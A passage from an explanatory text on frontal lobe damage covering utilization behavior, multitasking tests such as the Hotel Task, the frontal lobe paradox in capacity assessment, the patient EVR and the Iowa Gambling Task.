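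Chapados Noreau concludes that earlier cases probably involved damage to deeper structures, alone or together with the frontal cortex. In support of this, several case reports describe utilization after strokes in the thalamus or caudate that left the frontal cortex intact. But 19 of the 20 frontal patients had damage on only one side, whereas most of Lhermitte's first patients had damage on both. The researchers also tested people an average of about eight years after their injury, and utilization sometimes disappears as patients recover. The study shows that limited frontal damage rarely causes lasting utilization behavior, but it provides much less evidence about the early effects of large injuries to both sides.

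Utilization and imitation can also occur without an obvious brain injury. Lhermitte later examined 60 patients on a psychiatric ward and found one or both behaviors in 18 people with major depression. In another study, boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used objects more often and sooner than other boys.

### How much intelligence these patients keep

The frontal patients in Chapados Noreau's study had an average IQ of 108, close to the temporal patients' 107 and not significantly below the healthy participants' 112. But only one frontal patient used objects inappropriately, so the average is weak evidence about intelligence in people with utilization behavior.

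Flanagan and colleagues' patients, including the 27 who did not use objects, averaged 24 out of 30 on one dementia screening test and 124 out of 144 on another, which indicates mild general decline. Utilization seems to be more common in groups with lower scores, so in bvFTD it may partly reflect this decline. General decline is unlikely to be the whole cause, because two studies found utilization in most people with frontotemporal dementia but in none with Alzheimer's disease. However, Lhermitte's group reported it in ten Alzheimer's patients.

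The best evidence that reasoning can survive comes from Besnard's study of 60 patients, in which those who depended on their surroundings did about as well on executive tests as other frontal patients. But the other frontal patients may have been impaired too, and executive tests do not fully measure intelligence. Skillful use of a hammer or a carafe does not prove that reasoning survived either, since it relies on routines the person learned long before the injury.

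### Plenty of action, but no purpose behind it

Levy and Dubois defined apathy by the number of self-generated, purposeful acts. A person with utilization behavior may be apathetic by this definition even if they move a lot, because they mostly respond to nearby objects. People with auto-activation deficit usually need another person to prompt them, whereas an object such as a glass on the table is enough to prompt someone with utilization behavior.

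The neurologist Gary Goldberg proposed a theory that could connect inertia with this kind of excess. In his theory, a system on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which includes the supplementary motor area and the cingulate cortex, drives self-generated actions, while a system on the outer side responds to the surroundings. Damage to the inner system would reduce self-generated action and leave the surroundings to determine what the patient does. Consistent with this, one patient developed utilization behavior after a stroke affecting both supplementary motor areas, and another after damage to the left anterior cingulate and the right caudate. The theory does not explain why damage to these regions leaves some patients motionless even with objects around them.

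It is also unclear whether people with utilization behavior lack goals of their own or have goals that fail to control what they do. The psychologist Chris Frith and colleagues favor the first possibility. They suggest that these patients have no clear awareness of what they are trying to achieve, so they have nothing to compare an action with and do not notice that it is out of place. That would explain why they say they meant to do it. A study of a man with carbon monoxide poisoning points toward the second possibility. The study concluded that he failed to prioritize the goals of a task over other information he was holding in mind, and had trouble stopping an unsuitable response once it had been triggered.

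In Flanagan and colleagues' study, all 13 patients who imitated the examiners stopped when asked, but eight started again after a short interval. Those eight could follow a goal that someone else had just given them, but not for long.

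## Everyday disorganization despite good test scores

Some people with frontal damage start tasks willingly, follow instructions and do well on intelligence tests, yet cannot organize an ordinary day. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, describes three of them. All three had prefrontal damage from head injuries but scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage. One, known as A.P., kept his excellent intellect and social skills but became so unpunctual and disorganized that he never returned to work at his old level.

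Shallice and Burgess gave the patients two new tests. In each, the patients had to decide for themselves how to fit several simple jobs into 15 to 30 minutes. All three had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one job. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation as explanations.

### The Multiple Errands Test

For the Multiple Errands Test, the patients went to Lamb's Conduit Street, near the National Hospital in London. They had to buy items like a brown loaf and collect information for a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. Therapists have since adapted the test for hospital grounds, shopping malls and a virtual supermarket. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, every version has at least 12 tasks, and the original is so complex that it suits only high-functioning patients.

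An examiner could run a version on any small shopping street with a list like this:

1. Buy a brown loaf, a packet of throat pastilles, a birthday card, a stamp, a pencil and a bar of soap.
2. Write down the price of a pound of tomatoes, the library's closing time on Saturday, the name of the street's oldest pub and yesterday's highest temperature.
3. Meet the examiner outside the post office 15 minutes after starting.
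4. Tell the examiner when everything is done.

The rules might be to spend no more than £12, never enter the same shop twice, stay on the street, and talk to the examiner only at the meeting and at the end. The person carries the list and the rules, so they don't need to memorize them. The examiner follows at a distance and counts errors. OT Potential's *Multiple Errands Test*, a guide for occupational therapists, describes four kinds of error, illustrated here with invented examples.

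| Error | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency | A better strategy was available | Walking the length of the street three times for things sold in neighboring shops |
| Rule break | The person did something the rules forbid | Going back into the newsagent's for the pencil |
| Interpretation failure | The person misunderstood a task | Buying a pound of tomatoes instead of noting the price |
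| Task failure | The person did not complete a task | Missing the meeting at the post office |

Healthy people make some of these errors too, and they make more on a confusing street, so a score is hard to interpret without scores from healthy people in the same place. One version of the test, designed for use in different settings, clearly distinguished 21 people with severe brain injuries from 20 healthy people by their total errors. This was a fairly easy trial, because people with severe injuries often do badly on ordinary tests too. The test is most useful for people like A.P., whose difficulties ordinary tests can miss.

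### The Six Elements Test

The Six Elements Test can be done at a desk. The patient has three kinds of simple work to do, each in two parts. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version with picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. The examiner explains that there is not enough time to finish and that the aim is to do some of all six parts. In the original version, people had 15 minutes and were not allowed to do both parts of the same kind of work one after the other. The examiner gives no further instructions after starting the clock.

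A good plan is easy to find. A person could do the first part of the arithmetic, picture-naming and dictation tasks, then the second part of each, spending about two and a half minutes per part. The score is the number of parts the person attempts within the rules. Someone who does arithmetic for ten minutes and names pictures for the other five scores 2 out of 6, even if every answer is correct.

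### Switching without a signal

On most tests, the person gets a cue to change course. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the examiner says "wrong" after the rule has changed. Even the letter-monitoring task, which frontal patients often fail, flashes a plus or minus sign when they may have to switch sides. The Six Elements Test gives no such cue. A person doing sums always has another sum in front of them, and has to remember to switch to naming pictures while still busy with the sums.

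Shallice and Burgess concluded that their patients formed intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in front of them served as a reminder. Psychologists call the ability to remember an intention at the right time prospective memory. A person can have an excellent memory for past events and still have poor prospective memory, because a question usually prompts them to recall what the doctor said yesterday, but nothing may prompt them to take a pill at noon.

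*The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* identifies situations that cause these patients trouble: there are several possible ways to behave, the person has to decide what to do and when, and the person has to alternate between two or more tasks. Preparing a meal combines all of these. The cook can begin with the rice or the sauce, nobody says when to start the rice, and the sauce will burn if the cook becomes absorbed in chopping a salad.

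Some patients might also fail because they never make a workable plan, but this is unlikely to account for every case. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes people with frontal damage who can explain a logical way to do a task but then fail to carry it out. Patients might also lose track of time and not realize that ten minutes have passed. Neither of the original tests separates a poor sense of time from a forgotten intention very well.

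### The Hotel Task

The Hotel Task gives people more opportunity to keep track of time. Five jobs are laid out on a desk: making up bills, sorting coins from a charity collection, looking up telephone numbers, sorting conference labels and proofreading. The examiner says there is not enough time to finish them and asks the person to try all five within 15 minutes, to estimate how long each would take. The person must also press a button to open the hotel's garage doors after 6 minutes and close them after 12. A covered clock sits on the desk, and the person can lift the cover at any time.

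An even split would give each job three minutes, or 180 seconds. The main score adds up how far the person's times are from this ideal:

deviation = |t₁ − 180| + |t₂ − 180| + |t₃ − 180| + |t₄ − 180| + |t₅ − 180|

Each t is the number of seconds spent on one job. Suppose someone spends eight minutes on the coins, three on the bills, two on the labels and one on each of the other two jobs. The deviation is 300 + 0 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 600 seconds. Someone who sorts coins for the whole 15 minutes has a deviation of 1,440 seconds.

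Roca and colleagues gave the task to people with schizophrenia. Goitia, Manes and colleagues tested people with bipolar disorder whose mood was stable at the time (*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder*, 2017).

| Study | Patients' average deviation | Healthy people's average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (15 patients, 14 healthy people) | 519 seconds | 289 seconds |
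| Bipolar disorder (19 patients, 35 healthy people) | 596 seconds | 316 seconds |

The score counts each misallocated second twice, once as extra time on one job and once as time missing from another. If people worked for the full 15 minutes, the healthy groups spent about two and a half minutes on the wrong jobs, and the patients spent between four and five.

### Whether low fluid intelligence explains the failures

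In both the schizophrenia and bipolar studies, patients' Hotel Task deficit remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, but the same adjustment removed their deficits in card sorting, verbal fluency and Trail Making. In the schizophrenia study, Hotel Task scores were almost unrelated to fluid intelligence among patients and healthy controls (a correlation of 0.05). In the bipolar study, the correlation was 0.37.

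Neither study measured fluid intelligence with a matrix reasoning test. Both combined scores for repeating digits, learning a list of words, reproducing a complicated figure and joining numbers in order, which is a weakness because all these tasks depend heavily on memory or speed. A better test of reasoning might have explained more of the deficit. The bipolar patients' Hotel Task deficit was also larger to begin with, at 1.04 standard deviations compared with 0.54 to 0.77 for the tests whose deficits disappeared, so it was more likely to remain after an imperfect adjustment.

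Evidence from multiple sclerosis, which damages the insulation around nerve fibers, supports the same conclusion without adjusting for fluid intelligence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* compared 36 patients with 42 healthy people. The patients had lower fluid intelligence and did worse on card sorting, verbal fluency and Trail Making, but their multitasking scores did not differ significantly from the healthy group's. If multitasking depended mainly on fluid intelligence, the patients should have done worse on it too, though the study could have missed a small deficit.

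Healthy aging also affects fluid intelligence and multitasking differently. *Distinct aspects of frontal lobe structure mediate age-related differences in fluid intelligence* (Kievit, 2014) reports a study of more than 500 adults that used a ten-minute version of the Hotel Task to measure multitasking. Fluid intelligence fell steeply with age (a correlation of −0.67), while multitasking fell much less (−0.29). The two abilities correlated at 0.38. Part of the difference in age effects may come from measurement, because a single ten-minute session gives a rougher score than a test with dozens of puzzles, and rough scores weaken correlations.

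Intelligence and the ability to pursue goals are probably related but distinct. Someone who understands every rule and can do every task may still fail to move from one task to the next.

### Damage at the front of the frontal lobes

Researchers most often link poor multitasking to the frontal pole, the part of the brain directly behind the forehead, much of which is called Brodmann area 10. Roca and colleagues summarize an earlier study of people with frontal lesions, which related damage in this region to multitasking deficits that fluid intelligence could not explain. The frontal pole lies outside the multiple-demand network, so damage to it could make running errands difficult without lowering scores on matrix reasoning tests. In *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013) called the evidence linking the frontal pole to multitasking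 preliminary.

In a smaller study, *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking*, six patients with damage to the left frontal pole had to keep a main goal in mind while working on a subgoal. Patients who had lost more of left area 10 made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This means that ranking the six by damage gives almost the same order as ranking them by errors, with about one neighboring pair swapped. No other area showed a significant correlation.

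The patients' errors when they did two tasks at once correlated less strongly with the same damage, at 0.65, and this correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers took this as evidence that area 10 has a specific role in holding one goal while pursuing another. But six patients are too few to establish that the correlations of 0.94 and 0.65 differ.

Other regions probably contribute. *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) linked some aspects of multitasking to area 10 and its immediate surroundings, and others to the upper outer part of the right prefrontal cortex. Burgess also described cases in which multitasking was impaired but card sorting or verbal fluency was not, and cases of the reverse. A doctor who tests only card sorting or verbal fluency could therefore miss a serious problem.

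### The frontal lobe paradox

Some people with frontal lobe damage do well in interviews and tests but fail in everyday life. The neuropsychologist Kevin Walsh named this the "frontal lobe paradox" in 1985. Others call it the knowing-doing dissociation, after Teuber's 1964 chapter. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues prefer "Mesulam's mystery", after the neurologist Marsel Mesulam, who described such patients in 1986.

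One explanation is poor insight. The British Psychological Society article *Parliament and the 'Frontal Lobe Paradox'* (2018) describes people who have great trouble cooking, organizing their paperwork or remembering their medication but strenuously deny that they need help. They believe what they say because frontal damage has impaired their ability to monitor themselves, and their language is good enough to make the denial convincing. An interviewer who asks whether they take their medication may therefore get a wrong answer and believe it.

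Poor insight explains a misleading interview better than it explains a high test score, because a person's opinion of his own abilities does not help him solve a matrix problem. But poor insight may make his everyday difficulties worse, since a person who thinks his memory is fine has no reason to set an alarm or write a list.

The other explanation is that other people supply structure. The examiner does much of the organizing during a test, and hospital staff do something similar all day by serving meals at fixed times, bringing pills, and coming to the bedside for exercise sessions. A patient can seem well in both settings and run into trouble soon after going home. Outside structure explains why performance depends on the setting, which poor insight alone does not explain.

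In *Multiple task demands in action disorganization syndrome*, Morady and Humphreys tested two patients who made mistakes in everyday tasks with several steps. Both did better when they told the examiner how to do a task than when they did it themselves, so they must have kept much of the knowledge they needed. Their own performance also improved when the researchers removed the need to rely on a mental plan of the task or reduced the need to check for errors. These patients had trouble within a single familiar activity, whereas Shallice and Burgess's patients mainly had trouble dividing their time between several.

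### Reminders and training

If patients fail because nothing reminds them to switch, even a simple reminder should help. Tom Manly and colleagues, who devised the Hotel Task, tested this in 2002 with ten people who had brain injuries. In one condition, a tone sounded from time to time as a cue to think about the overall goal, without indicating which job to do next. The patients did worse on the task than healthy people of similar IQ when there was no tone, but the two groups no longer differed significantly when there was.

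This result strongly suggests that the patients still knew what the task required and could act on that knowledge once something interrupted them. It also fits Shallice and Burgess's idea of an intention that does not return by itself. However, the study had so few patients that it could have missed a remaining deficit. People who hear a tone every day may also learn to ignore it.

In goal-management training, people practice stopping to ask what they are supposed to be doing, dividing the goal into steps, memorizing the steps and checking their progress. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned people with traumatic brain injuries to brief goal-management training or to practice in motor skills. Only the goal-management group improved significantly on paper-and-pencil tasks designed to resemble everyday jobs that people with goal neglect find difficult.

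In an accompanying study, a woman who had trouble preparing meals after recovering from encephalitis received the same training. Her cooking improved, both by her own account and when researchers observed it. Her result is more realistic than that of the randomized trial, which measured desk work soon after an instructor had explained what to do, but it comes from one person who wanted to cook better. Neither result shows that people will still use the method months later, when using it is one more thing they have to remember to do without a cue.

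### How much direct evidence exists

Newstead and colleagues asked how much research supports the frontal lobe paradox, which neuropsychologists often describe as well known. In summer 2021, they searched five databases and search engines for six phrases: "frontal lobe paradox", "frontal lobe mystery", "knowing doing dissociation", "strategy application disorder", "frontal lobe syndrome" and "dysexecutive syndrome". They allowed news articles and government documents as well as research, and followed up references in the texts they found.

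A literature review of the "frontal lobe paradox" included 28 texts, chosen from 20,537 screened results after 52 were read in full. Eighteen were journal articles, and only three of those were empirical studies other than case reports. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and none of the seven used the term "frontal lobe paradox" or its synonyms. The best-known case is EVR, an accountant who, after brain surgery, kept an IQ above 130 but could not organize his life.

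Some of the later literature was circular. Four of the nine journal articles published since 2000 were position papers, which argued for a view and tended to cite earlier position papers. An influential one from 2018, by the psychologists Melanie George and Sam Gilbert, cited a paper whose authors had cited their own earlier paper. Three of the four news articles in the review could be traced to George and Gilbert, as could a briefing for British members of parliament.

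There may be more evidence than the review found. Its search terms did not include "multitasking" or the names of tests such as the Hotel Task, so it could easily have missed relevant experiments that never mentioned a paradox. One person did most of the screening, which also makes oversights more likely. The review is more convincing on the narrower point that nobody has established how common the paradox is or which illnesses the term should cover. BPS says the paradox probably affects many more people than one might think, but gives no figure.

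### Judging mental capacity by interview

The paradox matters in law because officials often rely on a conversation to decide whether a person can make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies to people who, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, cannot understand, remember, or use and weigh the information relevant to a decision, or cannot communicate a choice. An interview can show whether a person understands the information, but it is much less likely to show whether they will use it at home.

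Suppose a woman with a frontal injury refuses the daily help her doctor recommends. According to BPS, a local authority social worker or care manager usually assesses her capacity alone, in a short face-to-face interview, and can overrule other professionals. She explains clearly why people need to eat and take their medicine, and says that she manages both. An assessor who has no training in brain injury and has never seen her try to cook may conclude that she has the capacity to refuse. She then goes without help and may begin to neglect herself. George and Gilbert call it a "double whammy" that neither the patient nor most professionals know about the problem.

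Representatives of the society's neuropsychologists took the issue to parliament in July 2018, when the House of Lords was considering changes to the act. They asked for all social workers to be trained in brain injury before they assess capacity. They also wanted assessments to include evidence from occupational therapists, and from relatives or others who know the person well, about how well the person copes with important everyday tasks. Later that year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidelines for health and social care in England, advised that assessors may need to supplement interviews of people with executive dysfunction by observing them in real life.

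Such observation could lead assessors to make the opposite mistake of judging a capable person incapable. The act does not allow them to treat someone as incapable merely because they make an unwise decision, and a disorganized person may understand the risk of missed meals and still prefer to live without a carer. Failing the Multiple Errands Test therefore does not prove that a person lacks the capacity to refuse care. It is more relevant if the person denies the failures even after seeing the evidence, because they may then be unable to weigh the facts relevant to the decision. Newstead and colleagues agree that assessors need better methods, but warn against changing the law based on position papers instead of experiments.

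## Poor life decisions after ventromedial frontal damage

EVR, the accountant who could not organize his life after brain surgery, also made ruinous choices about money, work and marriage. The neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described him in 1985. For eight years he had failed to meet his responsibilities at work and at home. He scored so well on intelligence tests that people thought he was faking an illness.

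### EVR's life after surgery

EVR was 35 when doctors found a large tumor pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation to remove the tumor left him with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower part of the inner surface of both lobes, which together make up most of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

He went back to work three months later, but soon left to join a building business with a former coworker whom the company had fired. Family and friends warned him against the man, but he invested all his savings and went bankrupt, according to the original report quoted in *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023). According to Loring and Meador, he then lost several jobs, generally because he was late and disorganized. His wife of many years left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He later tried to persuade a socialite to back a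 luxury travel business, in which he would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

He also struggled with small decisions. Choosing a restaurant could take hours. He compared seating plans, menus and management, drove to each place to see how busy it was, and still could not decide. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He refused to throw away dead houseplants, five broken television sets or bags of empty juice cans.

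Two years after surgery, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance (mostly nonverbal) IQ of 108, and a memory score of 140, all on scales where 100 is average. His personality questionnaire results were normal, and one evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and needed psychotherapy. Some later accounts report an IQ above 130, which probably comes from a different testing session.

EVR's verbal score was well above average, but his performance score was not. As with Duncan's frontal patients, a good WAIS score alone does not show that he could still solve new problems well. Stronger evidence comes from the Wisconsin card sorting test, where he found all six rules in 70 cards. The usual version requires ten correct matches in a row for each rule, so he wasted very few cards. Frontal patients' failures on this test seem to reflect lost fluid intelligence, so EVR is unlikely to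 have lost much of it.

### The patient Damasio called Elliot

In *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of the 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot. The title refers to Gage, a railway foreman who survived an 1848 accident that drove an iron rod through his frontal lobes. His doctor later wrote that Gage made many plans, which were "no sooner arranged than they are abandoned".

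Damasio used pseudonyms to protect his patients' privacy, but Elliot is almost certainly EVR. Both accounts describe a man who had the same kind of tumor, lost his savings with a disreputable business partner, divorced twice and sorted the cards in exactly 70 attempts. Damasio also cites a 1991 study he wrote with Jeffrey Saver as the source of Elliot's tests of social reasoning, and *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) identifies the patient in that study as EVR.

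The book describes how Elliot, at work, could understand a client's documents and knew how to sort them, but might stop to read one carefully for the rest of the day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. Shallice and Burgess's patients had similar trouble dividing their time between tasks. Elliot also lost his disability benefits because several professionals had declared his mind intact. He got them back after Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his failures.

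Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot showed no sadness or frustration when he described the ruin of his life. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such subjects had once moved him but no longer did. By 1994, Damasio had studied 12 patients with similar damage, and all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

Other patients don't always fit this description. Messimeris and colleagues cite a larger study of combat veterans in which damage to both ventromedial areas was not associated with a greater loss of interest or pleasure. Questionnaires and interviews about pleasure could miss the detachment that Damasio noticed over many hours of conversation, but his patients may also have been unusually severe cases.

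### Solving social problems on paper

One possible explanation for EVR's decisions is that he had forgotten how people behave or what their actions usually lead to. Saver and Damasio tested this with five tasks.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of options | How to keep a spouse from getting angry about a broken flower pot | Normal |
| Consider consequences | What happens after a bank teller hands over too much money | Better than healthy people |
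| Find the means to a goal | How a newcomer to a neighborhood came to have good friends | Normal |
| Predict an outcome | Which cartoon panel shows what happens next | Normal |
| Justify a moral choice | Whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life | Between stages 4 and 5 of 5 |

At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

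Damasio points out that in the first four tasks the patient never had to decide what he himself would do, and his answers had no consequences. In a real quarrel over a flower pot, the spouse would reply, the situation would change, and the patient would need a new set of options. The tasks show that he still had the relevant knowledge and could use it when asked, but they don't show how he would choose.

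The tests EVR took also covered only part of what a person needs to know about other people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge* compared 20 people with ventromedial damage, 9 with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people on cartoon puzzles. The healthy people averaged 24.6 out of 37, and the ten patients with ventromedial damage on both sides averaged 17.8. The ventromedial group had trouble matching emotions shown in faces, gestures and postures, and filling in the missing panel of a story. They were not significantly worse at predicting what would happen next, the only one of these puzzles EVR had taken. A man who can explain social rules but misreads faces might well trust the wrong business partner.

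### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's own explanation is that these patients have lost the emotional signals that normally steer a decision. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, calls the signals somatic markers, from the Greek word for body, because emotions involve bodily changes such as a racing heart. A dubious business offer shows how the process is supposed to work:

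1. A person trusts an unreliable partner, loses money and feels terrible.
2. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between this kind of situation and this emotion. Other areas store the facts.
3. Years later, another unreliable person proposes a partnership. The facts come to mind, along with images of what might happen. At about the same time, the ventromedial cortex uses the stored link to reactivate the emotion, partly through the amygdala.
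4. The heart may actually speed up, and the brain registers the change. Damasio calls this the body loop. Alternatively, the brain areas that monitor the body may respond as if the change had happened, which he thinks is possibly more common.
5. The signal marks the imagined outcome as bad. The person may feel it as dread, or it may influence the decision without the person noticing.
6. The person turns the offer down at once, or reasons carefully about the few options that remain.

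Without markers, all options seem about equally good, and the person has to compare them all by logic. This is slow and makes little use of past experience, which would explain the hours EVR spent choosing restaurants. Damasio thinks the same loss can also lead to random and impulsive choices, which would explain the building business. But a theory that explains both slow and hasty decisions is hard to test on life stories, because almost any bad decision would fit it.

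### The Iowa Gambling Task

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues in Iowa introduced a card game that seemed to reproduce the patients' problem in the laboratory. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player does not know which cards carry penalties or that the game ends after 100 cards. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows.

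| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total after 8 cards | Total after 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

The value of ten cards is the gains minus the penalties:

bad deck: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

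good deck: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

On average, each card from a bad deck costs the player $25, and each card from a good deck earns $25.

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to the good ones. Patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad decks even after repeated losses. In a later experiment, the Iowa group measured sweating during the game. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, as if expecting a loss, but the patients did not. Messimeris and colleagues describe another gambling task in which such patients had normal bodily reactions to winning money. They seem to respond to a reward when they receive it, so general numbness would not explain their choices.

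*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (2025) describes three explanations that Bechara's group considered. The patients might be too attracted by gains, too little troubled by losses, or insensitive to future consequences. To test these, the group reversed the game, so that the good decks brought large losses at first and larger gains later. Someone too attracted by gains or too little troubled by losses should have liked these decks. The patients avoided them, while healthy players learned to choose them. The group concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

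Yet studies that offer a simple choice between a small reward now and a larger one later have had conflicting results. According to Messimeris and colleagues, some found that people with ventromedial damage were less willing to wait than healthy people, and others found no difference.

### Objections to the gambling results

The Iowa group argued in 1997 that healthy players start avoiding the bad decks before they know which ones are bad, so unconscious markers must be guiding them. Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004. They questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could nearly always say enough about the decks to explain their choices. The Iowa group replied that markers can be conscious as well as unconscious, and that knowledge did not correct their patients' choices. In the 1997 experiment, three of the six patients worked out which decks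 were bad and still chose from them. This result is good evidence that knowledge is not enough for a sound decision, but it gives little support to the claim that unconscious signals guide healthy players.

Another objection is that the patients may simply be slow to abandon a choice that used to pay. After eight cards, deck B has earned $800 without a penalty, twice as much as deck D. A sensible player would prefer deck B at that stage and have to reverse that preference later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks' heavy losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. Messimeris and colleagues also report that these patients have trouble in most experiments where a rewarded choice stops being rewarded.

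EVR could drop an old rule in card sorting, but the examiner in that test says "wrong" immediately, whereas Deck B in the card game can pay eight times in a row before the first penalty. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that an emotional signal may prompt a person to give up a choice that once paid, in which case the two explanations describe the same fault. The reversed game can't settle this, because healthy players had to change their preference there too. Still, trouble with reversals is the simpler account, because it explains the card game results without any signals from the body.

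People with other kinds of brain damage also fail the Iowa task. The evidence is mixed even within the frontal lobes. *Deficits in Social Knowledge* cites one study in which patients with damage to the outer side performed normally, and another in which four such patients and five with damage to the upper inner part had some impairment in decision tasks. Damasio's theory predicts some of these failures, since it places the amygdala and the areas that monitor the body in the same network as the ventromedial area. He also notes that other frontal patients who decide badly have additional impairments that ventromedial patients lack. For example, a patient who cannot keep track of wins and losses could fail without any emotional impairment. A low score alone is therefore poor evidence of where the damage is or what has gone wrong.

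### Preferences that keep changing

More recent experiments have tested how these patients compare the value of different options. Earlier studies found that they sometimes choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C, and then C over A. A person who really had such preferences could never settle on one of the three. But someone who merely changes their mind between choices could also choose this way.

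Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated these possibilities by repeating the choices. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with frontal damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair appeared 15 times. If a person always chooses according to some consistent ranking, even one that varies from moment to moment, the probabilities must obey this rule for any three items:

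P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 60% of the time. None of the 13 patients significantly broke the rule in any category.

The ventromedial patients' rankings varied more. In a model of each person's choices and reaction times, their variability was 0.12, compared with 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other frontal patients. In another set of pairs, each shown only once, about 10% of the ventromedial patients' choices contradicted their own overall ranking, compared with 6% for healthy people. The other frontal patients were almost as inconsistent on this second measure, at 9%, so inconsistency may not be specific to ventromedial damage.

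These effects are small, and the researchers deliberately chose items of similar value. The patients also did not agonize over choices as EVR did. They took 4.8 seconds to choose against their usual ranking, while healthy people took 6.4. But an unstable preference could matter more in a career or a marriage than in a choice of chocolate. An accountant has to keep preferring his job to a friend's exciting scheme for years, and one change of mind can cost him his savings. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the patients with the most changeable preferences also had the most turbulent lives.

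EVR's trouble choosing restaurants suggests a different difficulty, with combining many features into one judgment. *Under construction* (2020) reviews evidence that the ventromedial cortex combines information from different sources into an overall value. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with damage there weighed the features of artworks unusually but chose between houses much as other people did. They suggest that the region matters most when value depends on how the features combine. A restaurant's value might depend on how its menu, seating plan and crowd combine, though EVR's case alone can't show this.

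*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) reports that choices can become more rational after ventromedial damage. One of its patients, a 59-year-old man known as MJ, had rare damage confined to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes. He had held a demanding job before a brain hemorrhage changed his personality. Because emotion can mislead a gambler as well as warn him, losing some of its influence might help in certain laboratory games.

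### Planning several moves ahead

A board game has provided some of the clearest evidence that these patients' thinking can suffer too. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) had people play Four-in-a-Row against a computer. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. Ten people with ventromedial damage played worse than both eight people with other brain damage and 30 healthy people.

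The researchers fitted a model of planning to each player's moves. In the model, a player imagines a move, the opponent's best reply, the next move and so on, and judges each position by features such as three pieces in a row. The patients with ventromedial damage looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked an important feature. Either failing would be harmful in business, where a person has to foresee how a partner will respond and notice warning signs.

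The groups were small, and three of the ten patients also had damage to the ventral striatum or the upper inner part of the frontal lobes. A simpler planning task found no differences between larger groups, but hardly anyone in any group planned ahead. The board game results still weaken the claim that ventromedial damage leaves reasoning intact. Conventional tests may miss the loss because few of their questions require thinking through a long chain of moves and replies.

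### How these patients differ from people with apathy

EVR started a business, remarried and looked for investors, none of which a man with auto-activation deficit would have done without prompting. But EVR's choices did not form a stable course. Some undid what others had achieved, and he did not learn from the results.

Messimeris and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that people can still decide whether a reward is worth the work after ventromedial damage. When people move their eyes quickly for money, this damage moderately reduces their response to larger rewards, whereas damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum can abolish it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each loop between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia fails as a unit. KD, whose strokes damaged the deep end of the ventromedial circuit, hardly tried for large rewards, but damage at the cortical end seems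 to have a milder effect on effort.

The two conditions can overlap. Damasio notes that Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning. Damasio also retells the case of a New York stockbroker, known as patient A, whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in 1932. Surgeons had removed large parts of both frontal lobes, including everything EVR lost. Patient A could still calculate and play a good game of checkers, and he made plans to return to work but never carried out even the simplest of them. He became boastful and cruel in conversation but was passive and dependent in almost everything else.

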